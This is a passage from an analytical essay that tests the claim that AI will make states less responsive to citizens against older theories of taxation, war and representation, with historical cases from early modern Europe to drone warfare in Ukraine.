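# Taxes, soldiers and representation: older theories behind the claim that AI will make states less responsive

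## What the argument about AI and state responsiveness claims

Governments need the people they rule to pay taxes, serve as soldiers, work and staff the government, and they need most people to obey the law most of the time without police watching them. Political scientists and historians have long argued that this dependence, a ruler's need for something that people can withhold, explains much of why rulers grant people a say in government and attend to what they want. In the last few years, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have concluded from this idea that if AI systems come to do most of the work and most of the fighting, governments will need people much less and will have less reason to answer to them.

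*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in full. It distinguishes two ways in which people keep large institutions working roughly in their interest. They influence institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because every economy and state so far has needed human labour and thought. The paper argues that the implicit influence is easy to overlook, since nobody has seen a society without it, and that for states it may matter more than elections. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented.

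Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in the essay series The Intelligence Curse, by analogy with states that depend on oil revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, repeats the claim and adds that governments should pass such taxes soon, before they lose the incentive to do so.

### What citizens supply

Kulveit and colleagues work through three contributions that citizens make to the state: tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system.

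Most governments today rely heavily on taxing their citizens, so they gain when people are skilled, inventive and productive, and have a financial reason to pay for schools. If AI systems produced a large share of output, they would also generate a large share of government revenue, and the government's financial interest would shift towards the AI systems and their profits.

Security forces restrain a government in two ways. The government cannot do too much harm to its police and soldiers, or to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and might also let a government foresee a protest and stop it before it had any effect. AI would both reduce the state's need for cooperation and make refusal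 harder. Kulveit and colleagues think this combination sets AI apart from earlier technology.

In the legal system, people write, interpret and enforce the laws, using their own judgement throughout. If AI systems took over much of this work, less of that judgement would remain, and the law might become too complicated for anyone to use against the state without an AI's help. The legal system fits the general argument less neatly than taxes and soldiers do. A ruler needs money and soldiers, and the people who supply them can ask for something in return. A judge's discretion limits the ruler, but it isn't part of a bargain. Theories about bargaining over taxes and war therefore give little guidance on what would happen if that discretion disappeared.

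### The two older traditions

The idea of dependence is much older than the worry about AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly on why states came to include their populations and respond to them, and the political scientist Margaret Levi on how much taxation depends on voluntary compliance. They also cite Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani on the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from a source such as oil and little from taxing its population.

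The fiscal tradition starts from the ruler's need for money. It describes a fiscal contract, in which taxpayers supply revenue and the ruler gives them influence, services or legal protection in return. Moore (2004), in *Revenue, State Formation and Quality of Governance*, links the idea to the economist Joseph Schumpeter and states it as a causal claim that depending on broad taxes tends to make governments more accountable and representative than governments with other income. Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, gives the standard historical illustration, in which the monarchs of early modern Europe ceded some of their authority to parliaments in exchange for the ability to raise new taxes. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, add that taxpayers may get a better bargain when they can easily move their assets. The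 argument holds even if rulers are self-interested. Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), whose cases run from republican Rome to eighteenth-century Britain and beyond, treats rulers as predatory in a technical sense. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on taxation in classical Athens, explains that such rulers take as much revenue as they can, given their bargaining power and the costs of striking and enforcing a deal.

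The second tradition, bellicist theory, explains states and their institutions by the demands of preparing for and fighting war. The German historian Otto Hintze wrote an early version in the 1900s, and Tilly became its best-known author. Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) compares European rulers to racketeers who sold protection, often against dangers they had created themselves. Rulers fought to overcome their rivals, and to fight, they had to extract money, men and supplies from their populations. When ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. Tilly acknowledged that the essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name"; he was condensing an argument from his historical work, mainly on France. Other bellicist writers connect mass armies with wider political rights.

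The traditions overlap a good deal because war was the usual reason for a new tax. They also already contain the pessimistic half of the AI argument. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* summarises the theory of Levi and of Bates and Lien, which predicts that taxpayers who have little to bargain with will get few public goods, more coercion and no accountability.

Writers on AI tend to use a short version of Tilly's account that leaves out the role of resistance. In the full account, rulers made concessions when people who had what the rulers needed fought to keep it. A ruler who needed grain and met no resistance took the grain without making concessions.

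### What a state could stop providing

"Less responsive" can mean a loss of representation, responsiveness, democracy or welfare. Representation is a say in government decisions through institutions, such as a parliament's consent to taxes or a vote in elections. Responsiveness is the degree to which government decisions follow what the governed want, with or without such institutions. Democracy requires more than representation, because it must have regular, free and fair elections in which all adult citizens may vote and run for office. Welfare is how well people live, in terms of health, income and safety.

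A state can provide any of these without some of the others. Early modern parliaments represented only a small part of the population, in kingdoms that were not democracies. A government can also respond to people who have no vote. Even without a parliament, the revenue-seeking government that Bates and Lien describe may adopt the policies taxpayers prefer because doing so makes them more willing to pay.

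Democracies can respond very unequally to their citizens. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), an article sceptical that democracies can control AI companies, notes that regular, free and fair elections are compatible with great inequalities of power, wealth and influence. Tilly wrote in *Contention and Democracy in Europe, 1650-2000* that in every European national regime he knew of, except during a few revolutionary moments, a few rich and well-connected men had disproportionate influence. If he was right, ordinary people have less influence to lose than the word "democracy" suggests, and any fall in responsiveness would have to be measured from that lower level.

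Welfare is the easiest of the four to confuse with the rest. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar income per head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, in which child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. Both countries had autocracy and oil, so these cannot explain the difference. *Position* overlooks this variation when it names Oman among the rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That description is hard to reconcile with such a fall in child deaths.

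With AI, rising welfare could hide a decline in state responsiveness. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which crime falls, public services improve and tax revenue grows while citizens lose their influence over what the government does. Drago and Laine are more pessimistic and expect governments to stop investing in people's welfare too.

### The chain of premises

Written out step by step, the argument looks like this:

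1. The state needs some resource, such as money or soldiers.
2. People control that resource and can withhold it.
3. The ability to withhold it gives them bargaining power.
4. The ruler makes a concession in order to get the resource.
5. The concession becomes an institution, such as a parliament that must consent to taxes.
6. AI supplies the resource instead.
7. The ruler withdraws the concession, or lets it lose its force.

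The older theories cover the steps from a state's need for taxes and soldiers to representative institutions. The evidence on those steps is plentiful, if contested. It includes the history of European parliaments, war finance and conscription, and statistical tests of whether taxation makes modern governments accountable. Research on why people pay taxes bears on whether they can withhold them. Evidence on the last two steps is much thinner, and no one has yet observed a state replacing its taxpayers and soldiers with AI. Economists have modelled how automation affects government budgets, and oil states show how governments behave when they have another source of income.

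Each step in the argument can be wrong even if the others are right. Some states never needed much from their people. Tilly notes that until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live on the income from their own property and to levy taxes only for war. He also notes that many states formed through decolonisation got their weapons and military expertise from foreign powers. Their rulers did not have to bargain with their own people for the means of war, and they usually ended up with powerful armies that faced few constraints. This precedent is worrying if a government could likewise buy its security forces from an AI company.

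People may also supply a resource without being able to withhold it. Denmark lay at the entrance to the Baltic and could collect customs from ships that had to pass its checkpoints, so merchants who needed the route could hardly refuse to pay. Tilly treats this kind of trade as much cheaper to tax than land.

People who could refuse may still not organise. In another article, on the politics of taxation in poorer countries, Moore finds that taxpayers there have mostly not mobilised as those in many rich countries have, for instance by winning referendums that cap government spending. Tax politics in poorer countries consists largely of small lobbies seeking exemptions from import duties and single large firms haggling with officials over their assessments. These governments need revenue from taxpayers, but most taxpayers get no political voice in return.

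A ruler who faces organised opposition can repress it or buy off the most influential people. Tilly writes that European kings gave powerful local lords tax exemptions, honorific offices and claims on the treasury. These concessions tied the lords to the crown without giving anyone else a say. A ruler can also make a concession that changes policy but creates no lasting institution.

The most damaging doubt historians have raised concerns the claim that bargaining over taxes produced representative institutions. Scholars usually support this claim with two precedents, premodern Europe and the American Revolution. In *Taxation and the Coercive Origins of Consent and Representation*, Boucoyannis (2013) disputes the whole logic. On the American case, she argues that the colonists won representation by overthrowing the British government, not by making their taxes conditional on it. If representation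 had other sources, losing tax leverage would not by itself undo it, though AI might weaken those sources too.

AI also might not supply what the state needs. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) presents an economic model of government budgets. Governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so in the model the deficit grows when automation shifts income from wages to capital, unless spending on public services falls as a share of the economy. A government short of money has to bargain with somebody, most likely AI owners, meaning the people, firms or states with legal control of the AI systems, chips and data centres that produce income. The state would then depend on a much smaller group than it does now.

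The AI argument also requires AI to replace every resource that gives people real leverage, whereas the older theories can explain a concession with just one resource that people could withhold. A state that lived on AI revenue but still recruited its army from the general population would have good reason not to antagonise that population.

Finally, a government that stops needing its people may still leave their institutions in place. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable bureaucracy before it found oil, and it remained one. It is unclear whether Norway is an exception. *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* reports that some scholars think oil bolsters authoritarian rule, while others think it stabilises every kind of regime. If the second group is right, AI revenue could help to preserve democracy in countries that already have it.

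Kulveit and colleagues argue that states could become less responsive without abolishing elections. They expect that democratic procedures might continue while politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is. They add that once most people contribute little in taxes or otherwise, the state would lose less by rolling back their civil liberties. That seems right, but someone in government would still have to want the rollback and get it past legislators who, as long as elections count, owe their seats to the people losing their rights.

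## Paying for war: Tilly's account of rulers bargaining with subjects

Tilly set out his account of war and the state in a 1985 essay comparing rulers to racketeers and in the book *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). The essay describes how fighting wars led rulers to build institutions. In the book, Tilly asks why rulers who faced similar wars ended up with such different governments. In both works, rulers build states without meaning to, creating tax offices, courts and assemblies as by-products of trying to defeat their rivals.

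### From war to institutions

Tilly divides states' use of organised force into four activities. War making removes rivals outside the ruler's territory, and state making, in his narrow sense, removes rivals inside it. Protection deals with the enemies of the ruler's supporters. Extraction, which ranges from plunder to regular taxation, supplies the means for the other three.

These activities reinforce one another. A lord who fights well comes to dominate a territory. To keep fighting, he takes men, food, transport and money from the people living there. For this he needs tax collectors, account keepers and police, and he has to disarm or buy off local lords who could resist him. He can then extract more for the next war. People who lend him money or help him control the rest of the population get protection against their own enemies in return.

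In 1522 the French king Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from Paris merchants, at 12.5 per cent interest, to fight the emperor Charles V. By 1595 France's national debt had reached 300 million francs, and when Louis XIV died in 1715 it was about 3 billion, or about eighteen years of royal revenue. In Britain, taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Taxes seldom fell back to their old level in peacetime. Tilly's rule of thumb is that the more an activity cost, the more organisation it left behind.

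In this cycle, representation comes from resistance, which Tilly thought achieved much more when part of the ruling class joined in. The rebellions of the Tudor period changed English institutions far less than the revolution of 1640, when much of the gentry turned against Charles I. Once a ruler had made concessions, courts and assemblies could hold him to them, and lenders and experts could withdraw their help. In a short article for MERIP, a research organisation on the Middle East, Tilly explained that generals came to depend on civilians too, because military expansion had created the tax systems and civilian bureaucracies that kept armies going. He claimed that bargaining over the means of war had involved European citizens in creating checks on arbitrary power, but he would not quite say that war caused democracy.

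In the 1990 book, Tilly compares early states to wasps, which stung their victims but did not suck them dry, and later ones to locomotives. The locomotives were much heavier and took in far more, but they could run only on rails of civilian supplies and staff. Writers on AI expect states to manage without this civilian support.

Tilly also borrows the economic historian Frederic Lane's way of working out who gains from protection. Lane treated governments as sellers of protection, whether or not people wanted to buy it. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds, but can collect 75 million in taxes. Lane calls the 25 million difference tribute. A monarch who owns the government will make the tribute as large as he can. Officials who run it for themselves will keep costs high, since the costs include their own wages. Citizens in control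 would push down both costs and tribute.

If AI systems cut the cost of protection to 20 million, the monarch could keep 55 million instead of 25 million, while a government under citizens' control could lower taxes or spend the difference on public services. Lane's scheme takes control of the government as given. The dispute over AI is about whether citizens would keep that control once the government needed less from them.

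### Why similar wars produced different governments

The 1990 book explains the differences between European states by the coercion and capital available to their rulers. Coercion means armed force and the power to compel people, and capital means the wealth of merchants and cities, which a ruler could tax or borrow. As *Millennium of European State Formation* summarises the theory, coercion-intensive states were usually territorial monarchies or princedoms, and capital-intensive ones were usually city-states. States that combined the two followed a path Tilly calls capitalized coercion.

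Brandenburg-Prussia took the coercion-intensive path. It had few people and little trade to tax, but it tried to match the armies of much larger neighbours. Landlords controlled the peasants, so the ruler had to bargain with the landlords. In 1653 the elector Frederick William obtained several years' taxes from the Brandenburg nobility and in return confirmed their power over their peasants. He later taxed without the consent of the estates, the assembly of privileged groups. The army required an immense bureaucracy, and Tilly writes that the effort militarised much of German social life.

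The Dutch Republic was much larger than a city-state, but it took the capital-intensive path. Its merchants could pay for ships and hired soldiers. Because the economy was rich and commercial, Holland collected high taxes with a small fiscal staff. Wealthy merchant families lent money to the government and also sat on the city councils that had to agree to its taxes. They had a great deal of say, but few other people did. Tilly observes that oligarchies of the protected classes tended to dominate politics where protecting trade came first, as in Venice and Holland.

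England is an example of capitalized coercion. The crown ruled a sizeable territory of landlords and tenants, and it could also tax London's trade through customs and excise, a tax on goods sold within the country. Rulers on this path brought cities into the state and put their wealth to productive use instead of merely extracting it. They could both raise and pay for large armies, and over time their kind of state prevailed over the others. To raise money, an English government had to deal with landowners and merchants, both of whom sat in Parliament.

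Rulers bargained on all of these paths, but they had to satisfy different people, who wanted different things. A merchant could hide his money or refuse to lend it, so a ruler did better with the merchant's agreement, and an assembly was a convenient place to get it. A Prussian landlord could offer grain and men, and wanted to run his estate without interference. The elector could grant him that without giving him a lasting say over taxes. This bargain depended on the peasants' work and left them worse off.

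The Prussian case is a problem for any simple version of the claim that a ruler's dependence protects people, because the Prussian state needed its population at least as badly as the Dutch one did. Tilly paid more attention to the common people in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*, which begins in the spring of 1793, when France lost a major battle at Neerwinden, its general defected and the government called for a larger army. States that wanted mass armies had to deal with ordinary people much more directly.

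### Arms and money from abroad

Tilly argues that before the twentieth century, a state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear, so few rulers could avoid raising the means of war at home. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union lent, gave or sold arms to friendly governments, which could then survive without raising those means from their own subjects. Sometimes the foreign power also guaranteed the country's borders, which left army officers with little to fear from neighbouring states and strong reason to seize power. Tilly thought that armies in the old states of Europe had almost never been so much stronger than every other organisation in the country.

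Tilly's discussion of client states is closer to the AI argument than his account of Europe is. The European account explains why rulers made concessions, so its reasoning has to be reversed to get a prediction about AI. The client states are direct examples of what can happen when a government gets its armed force without asking much of its own people.

The parallel with AI is weaker in other respects. Most of these states were new and their rulers had few concessions to take back, whereas many governments that adopt AI will already have parliaments, courts and voters. The client armies were also made up of people, and officers with foreign weapons could turn on the ruler as easily as on the population. A ruler might hope to avoid that danger by using machines that obeyed him. A foreign patron can attach conditions to its help or withdraw it, and so could an AI company, unless the government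 owned the systems and could run them itself.

Outside help did not always produce a weak state. According to *Foreign aid, war/military, and state building of cold war Taiwan* (2009), scholars have used Tilly to argue that many Third World states failed partly because, unlike early modern European states, they did not fight continuous international wars. Taiwan received a great deal of American aid in the 1950s and early 1960s and built a capable state, while its government kept the island under martial law until 1987. The threat from mainland China gave that government a strong reason to build up its administration and army, regardless of what American aid covered. Taiwan therefore supports Tilly on war and state capacity, and also shows that a government can become highly capable without giving people much say.

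Nineteenth-century Latin America had many wars but mostly weak states. In *Blood and Debt* (1997), the sociologist Miguel Centeno compared how governments there raised money and how war affected their taxes. Wars generally left debts and did little to build up domestic taxation. Governments could borrow abroad and tax imports at the ports without assessing anyone's land or income. Centeno argues that war strengthened institutions where a government had already established its authority and had allies in society who would help it collect taxes, and that these governments often had neither. His comparison can't show how much of the result was due to foreign money, since a government too weak to tax would have had to borrow anyway.

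Didac Queralt tried to get around this problem in *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run* (2019). He studied wars around the world from 1816 onwards and used the periods when international credit became scarce. Governments at war had little control over financial crises in the lending countries, so using these periods is closer to an experiment than comparing governments that borrowed with those that didn't. Countries that fought while credit was scarce had stronger tax systems in the long run. Queralt also found that paying for war with taxes made rulers more likely to adopt power-sharing institutions. He thinks these institutions made the effect last, because taxpayers with a say over spending had less reason to resist the tax.

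A ruler who borrowed abroad still needed his taxpayers if he repaid the loan, because he eventually had to raise taxes to do so. War loans failed to strengthen the tax system when the government defaulted and its creditors then forgave the debt or took some other source of income in exchange. Likewise, a state that paid an AI company for its security forces out of ordinary taxes would still need its taxpayers, as it does now to pay soldiers. It would stop needing them only if AI also brought in the revenue or somebody else paid.

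### State capacity and representation

The evidence for Tilly's theory is strongest on the size and strength of states. Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues compared the changing borders of European states with the record of wars between 1490 and 1790, and found that war played a large part in the states' territorial expansion. This supports Tilly's account of how states grew, but doesn't bear on how they governed.

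In *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015), Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth looked at why war strengthened some states and left others behind. In their model, two rulers each decide whether to centralise their tax system, knowing that they may have to fight each other. Their choice depends on how much money improves the chance of winning. If it makes little difference, the threat of war discourages investment, because a ruler may build up a source of revenue and then lose it to the victor. If money is decisive, the ruler of a cohesive country invests heavily, while the ruler of a divided one, who would find centralisation expensive, stops competing. Gennaioli and Voth used data on 374 battles to check whether money helped to win wars, and concluded that the evidence fitted the model. As guns, fortresses and standing armies made war more expensive, the gap between strong and weak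 European states widened.

A ruler in this model can do all of this without consulting anyone. If AI made military strength depend more on money and less on the number of soldiers, the model implies that governments would compete harder for revenue. But it gives no reason to expect them to raise that revenue from ordinary taxpayers, or to offer anything in return.

Tilly explains representation in much less detail. His 1985 essay has only a few lines on the concessions that resistance produced, and it doesn't explain why a ruler would grant an assembly when a tax exemption might be enough. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, most early modern rulers and cities raised revenue mainly by overcoming obstacles to cooperation, not by coercion, with England and maybe France as exceptions. Leagues of cities, for instance, pooled their limited resources for defence.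 If this is right, some institutions that look like concessions to angry taxpayers were arrangements people made because they wanted protection.

Brian Downing's *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992) nearly reverses the bellicist account of representation. Downing argues that much of medieval Europe already had representative assemblies, self-governing towns and legal limits on rulers before war became expensive, and he compares what happened to them afterwards in several countries. In Brandenburg-Prussia and France, rulers had to fight large land wars with resources extracted from their own populations, and they crushed or bypassed the assemblies that stood in the way. England was protected by the sea, the Dutch had wealth and allies, and Sweden fought in Germany largely on foreign subsidies and plunder. These countries kept more of their constitutional government. Poland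 kept its assembly but did not build a modern army, and its neighbours partitioned it.

With so few countries, other explanations are possible. England and the Dutch Republic were also unusually commercial, which on Tilly's theory would be enough to give merchants a say. Sweden is harder to reconcile with the theory, because its assembly survived while its kings were getting much of what they needed for war from outside the country. Absolute monarchy came in 1680, when the crown was short of money after another war, and lasted until 1718.

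Tilly's client states and Downing's Sweden both got the means of war from outside, with opposite results for their people. The results probably differed because Sweden already had an assembly and a nobility able to defend it, while the client states had little that could restrain an army. Most of today's democracies are closer to Sweden in this respect. A ruler who badly needs resources has a reason to bargain with an assembly, and also a reason to destroy it if it refuses. If AI met that need, both reasons would weaken. The assembly's fate would then depend on who else had a reason to attack it, and on whether its defenders still had any power of their own.

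## Soldiers, political rights and armies that need fewer people

The landlords and merchants in Tilly's account could bargain with a ruler because they had money or control over peasants. Most men had neither, but a ruler might still need them as soldiers. The idea that military service brings political power is very old. An anonymous Athenian pamphlet, probably from the fifth century BC, says the poor had influence in Athens because they rowed the warships.

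The sociologist Stanislav Andreski generalised the idea in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio is the share of the population that a state uses for war. He expected less inequality where the ratio was high, because rulers who need many people to fight have to keep them loyal. He also thought it mattered how easily armed men could hold down everyone else. *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a post on the blog Liberty and Power, quotes his view that better transport and the growing superiority of organised armies over unarmed people had made holding them down "fairly easy". So in 1954 he was already considering both parts of the military argument about AI, the need for soldiers and the ease of repression.

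The ratio doesn't explain how service leads to rights, a step Yagil Levy calls convertibility. He criticizes theories of war and state formation for neglecting how much the rewards of service vary.

### Why a promise to soldiers might require the vote

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, try to explain the step with a formal model. A rich elite rules a poorer majority and drafts them when war comes. Soldiers would rather not fight hard, and their superiors can't fully observe whether they do. If too few fight hard, the country loses, and the enemy takes a fixed share of everyone's income from then on. The elite can motivate the soldiers by promising to tax the rich and share the money, but only if the soldiers believe the promise will still hold after the war.

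In the model, another war is fairly likely just after one has ended. If it doesn't come, the country enters a more stable peace. Suppose the yearly chance of war is one in three at first and one in fifty later. An elite that broke its promise during the stable peace would lose the next war, because the soldiers would no longer fight for it, but on average it would enjoy fifty years of low taxes first. The soldiers can foresee this, so they may not believe the promise.

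Granting the vote solves the problem that the elite may later break a promise of money. The elite grants it soon after the war, when another war is likely and cheating the soldiers would be dangerous. From then on the majority sets taxes, so the elite's wish to go back on the deal no longer matters. If every year of peace were equally dangerous, soldiers would find a promise of money just as believable as a promise of the vote, and the elite would never concede the vote.

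The outcome also depends on how much the elite would lose if defeated. If it would lose little, it concedes nothing. If it would lose a great deal, soldiers can trust a promise of redistribution, since the elite would never risk a war without their help. The elite concedes democracy only when its potential loss is between these extremes and fighting demands so much of soldiers that they need a large reward.

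If machines could win the war, this elite would have no reason to promise anything. This prediction applies to countries where the majority can't vote yet. In the model, democracy is permanent once it exists, so Ticchi and Vindigni don't explain how an elite might take the vote back after it stops needing soldiers. Their argument also applies only to mass armies. They don't expect wars fought by professional soldiers to spread the vote.

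### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

Mass armies turn out to be a fairly short episode. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. In the working paper that preceded the article, Onorato and colleagues give these averages for years in which the powers were at war:

| Century | Average size of forces | Share of population |
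|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They explain the rise of mass armies by changes in transport. Before railways, an army ate what it could find nearby, so one of several million men would soon have starved. France made the first major military use of railways in 1859. After that year, great powers at war had on average about 2 million more men under arms than before, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. The French Revolution, which many scholars treat as the start of mass warfare, made no clear difference across the thirteen countries. Even in France, the force of 1918 was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's at its peak.

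A country might have built railways because it wanted a large army. Onorato and colleagues point to evidence that governments expecting a conflict usually took control of railways without building more. They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which had much less use for trains. The navy grew by a little over 150 per cent between 1813 and 1917, while the army grew by 1,231 per cent.

The trend reversed after 1970, around the time modern cruise missiles arrived. The average force shrank by about 1.2 million people, and the share of the population serving fell by 2 percentage points. Accurate long-range weapons made gathering many soldiers in one place less useful and more dangerous. The evidence for this shift is weaker, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the link with missiles disappears when the two world wars are excluded from the data. Still, it is hard to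 dispute that the need for soldiers was falling for decades before the current worry about AI.

Large armies also changed who served. In much of nineteenth-century Europe, a man with money could avoid the draft through an exemption or by paying a substitute. Onorato and colleagues find that longer railway networks were associated with universal conscription, which ended most of these ways to avoid service, but not with conscription in general. They find no clear relation between missiles and how states recruited.

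In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Scheve and Stasavage argue that mass war made heavy taxes on the rich seem fair, as compensation for the unequal sacrifice of those who were drafted while others made money. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Unlike Ticchi and Vindigni's bargain, this argument rests on ideas of fairness and doesn't require soldiers to threaten to withhold anything. But a war fought mostly by machines would also weaken the fairness case for taxing the rich, because far fewer people would make that sacrifice.

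### Mass armies without democracy, and votes without mass armies

Prussia fits poorly with the theory that mass armies lead to democracy. After Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806, Prussia abolished serfdom and then made men serve five years in the army and fourteen in the militia. In the 1880s Bismarck's government introduced insurance against sickness and accidents, followed by pensions. German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but a federal council under Prussian control held much of the power, and Prussia's own elections gave more weight to the votes of the rich.

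Ticchi and Vindigni count this as a success for their model. They argue that Prussia had no natural borders, so its elite stood to lose a great deal from defeat and could make believable promises of social reform without granting the vote. That may be right, but they don't measure the threat. Their model allows for three outcomes (no concession, welfare or democracy), so it can fit almost any country if one chooses the level of threat after seeing the outcome.

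The Soviet Union is harder to fit into the model. It raised one of the largest armies in history during the Second World War, but its citizens still could not vote the government out afterwards. It also used force against its own soldiers. Stalin's Order No. 227 of July 1942 called for penal battalions and for units stationed behind the front to stop unauthorised retreats. The model leaves little room for such coercion, because it assumes that states must use rewards to get the effort from soldiers that supervision can't secure.

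Mass war also can't explain many extensions of the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. Britain had given the vote to a large share of its men by 1900 but had no conscription until 1916. Ticchi and Vindigni's own list of countries that adopted universal suffrage around the First World War includes Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which all stayed neutral. Their governments may have feared they would have to fight, but unions, parties and women's movements had also been demanding the vote for years.

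Another explanation is fear of revolution. *Tearing at the Seams* (Von Knebel, 2026) cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites in several European countries extended the vote to prevent unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 reform, reportedly said he aimed to prevent the need for revolution.

Onorato and colleagues find that democracies at war mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other regimes did. This could be because service earned people rights or because people with rights were more willing to serve, and the statistics don't show which. Mass war probably gave governments a strong reason to offer ordinary people something, and they were more likely to offer the vote where a movement was already asking for it.

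### Soldiers who refuse

A government that fears revolution also needs soldiers and police at home, and they can refuse to act. In March 1917 Tsar Nicholas II ordered the Petrograd garrison to put down mass protests. Soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired into a crowd on 11 March. The next morning some of them mutinied, killed their commander and went to other barracks to urge the troops there to join them. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had changed sides, and the tsar abdicated on 15 March.

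In Beijing in 1989, the army obeyed orders to move against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, even though Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it there. The authorities removed him and later imprisoned him. His army advanced without him on the night of 3 June, together with units from other regions, and the troops killed at least hundreds of people. The Petrograd mutiny succeeded because it spread from one barracks to the next, while the Chinese leadership could replace a single general who refused.

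Autonomous weapons would take most of the people out of this process. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, notes that draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny have occurred in the war in Ukraine, and says these problems will be solved once robots predominate. Remotely piloted drones change less, since a pilot can still refuse orders. But a government needs fewer pilots than riflemen, and it can choose them for loyalty and keep them far from the crowd.

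With so few people involved, each could also do more damage. A technician might be able to disable a whole fleet. Engineers have already refused military work. In 2018 Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to support targeting, after its employees protested. Palantir took over much of the work, so their refusal, like General Xu's, had little effect.

### What an automated army still needs

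In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi using only machines. According to Severini, several kinds of drone, along with ground robots with machine guns, overran the positions and cleared mines while the soldiers piloting them stayed off the battlefield. Most such systems need a constant radio link, which the enemy can jam, so both sides also steer drones through long fibre-optic cables. Fully autonomous drones have killed people in this war, but they are still a small part of it. Severini expects machines to take over more of the fighting while people move into maintenance, refinement and training.

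Drones can still require a lot of people. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. The small attack drones common in Ukraine need only a few people each, but an army uses them in enormous numbers, and people also have to build them, arm them and bring them to the front. In 2024 Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for drones and lowered the minimum draft age for men from 27 to 25. Drones have helped it cope with a severe shortage of soldiers, but they have not ended the shortage.

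Wartime workers can have leverage over the state too. Ticchi and Vindigni suggest that women got the vote partly in return for their work in the two world wars, much of it in jobs that men had left. If that is right, replacing soldiers with robots would shift some of the state's dependence to the people who make and repair the robots. The state's dependence on these workers would end only if AI automated their work as well.

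Several European governments are looking for more soldiers. Many had ended the draft after the Cold War. Latvia restored it in 2023, and in October 2025 Croatia's parliament voted to bring back two months of compulsory training. Denmark extended its draft lottery to women in 2025. Germany passed a law in December 2025 that requires young men to fill in a questionnaire and, later, to attend a medical examination. Service remains voluntary unless parliament votes to make it compulsory, and the government is offering about 2,600 euros a month to attract recruits. These changes fit what *Determinants of Military Conscription* (Asal, Conrad and Toronto, 2016) found, that states at war or in a rivalry with another state are more likely to conscript.

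The new armies will still be small by historical standards. Germany wants about 260,000 active soldiers by the mid-2030s, roughly 0.3 per cent of its population, whereas France had more than 15 per cent under arms in the First World War. Germany's need for recruits has led it to offer young people more, but it gives the population as a whole far less leverage than a mass army might have.

### Predictions of democratic decline

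Von Knebel describes two main paths from democracy to dictatorship, automated armies and economic inequality. With automated armies, governments would no longer need to reward citizens for fighting, and they could detect and suppress a revolt more easily. He thinks these military changes add to the danger, but he considers the automation of work the larger threat. He also thinks drones are unlikely to replace people in defence entirely in the near term. However, if autonomous weapons became widely available outside governments, he notes, rulers would again have reason to keep the public content.

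The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in his slides *Democracy and Robots* that a government seizes wealth and represses its people when it gains more than it spends on doing so. Military robots reduce that spending, and industrial robots make people less valuable as workers. He makes an exception for knowledge work, which he thinks a government can't get by force and has to reward. But the exception protects people only while they do the knowledge work themselves, and current AI systems already do some of it.

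Severini adds that leaders may start wars more readily if few of their citizens will die. The usual form of this argument is that conscription restrains leaders by spreading the burden of war across the population. Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, calls the evidence for this effect inconclusive at best and argues that the military's size relative to society deserves more attention than how it recruits.

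Recent history is a problem for all these predictions. Since about 1970, the great powers have needed a much smaller share of their people as soldiers, yet democracy became more common over the same period. If democracy had depended on mass armies, their decline should have visibly damaged it by now. One reply is that governments still needed people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, and that AI could reduce all of these needs together. This is reasonable, but it implies that the decline of mass armies was not enough by itself to weaken democracy.

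Gartzke also doubts that automation will make war harmless to civilians. If two countries send robots against each other, the side that loses its robots can still refuse to give in, so the winner may attack civilians to force a surrender. A government in such a war would still need its people to put up with bombardment, even if it needed few of them to fight. Under Ticchi and Vindigni's logic, the government would then have some reason to keep its people on its side, at least while they could force it to surrender.

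## Tax compliance as conditional consent: Levi's theory

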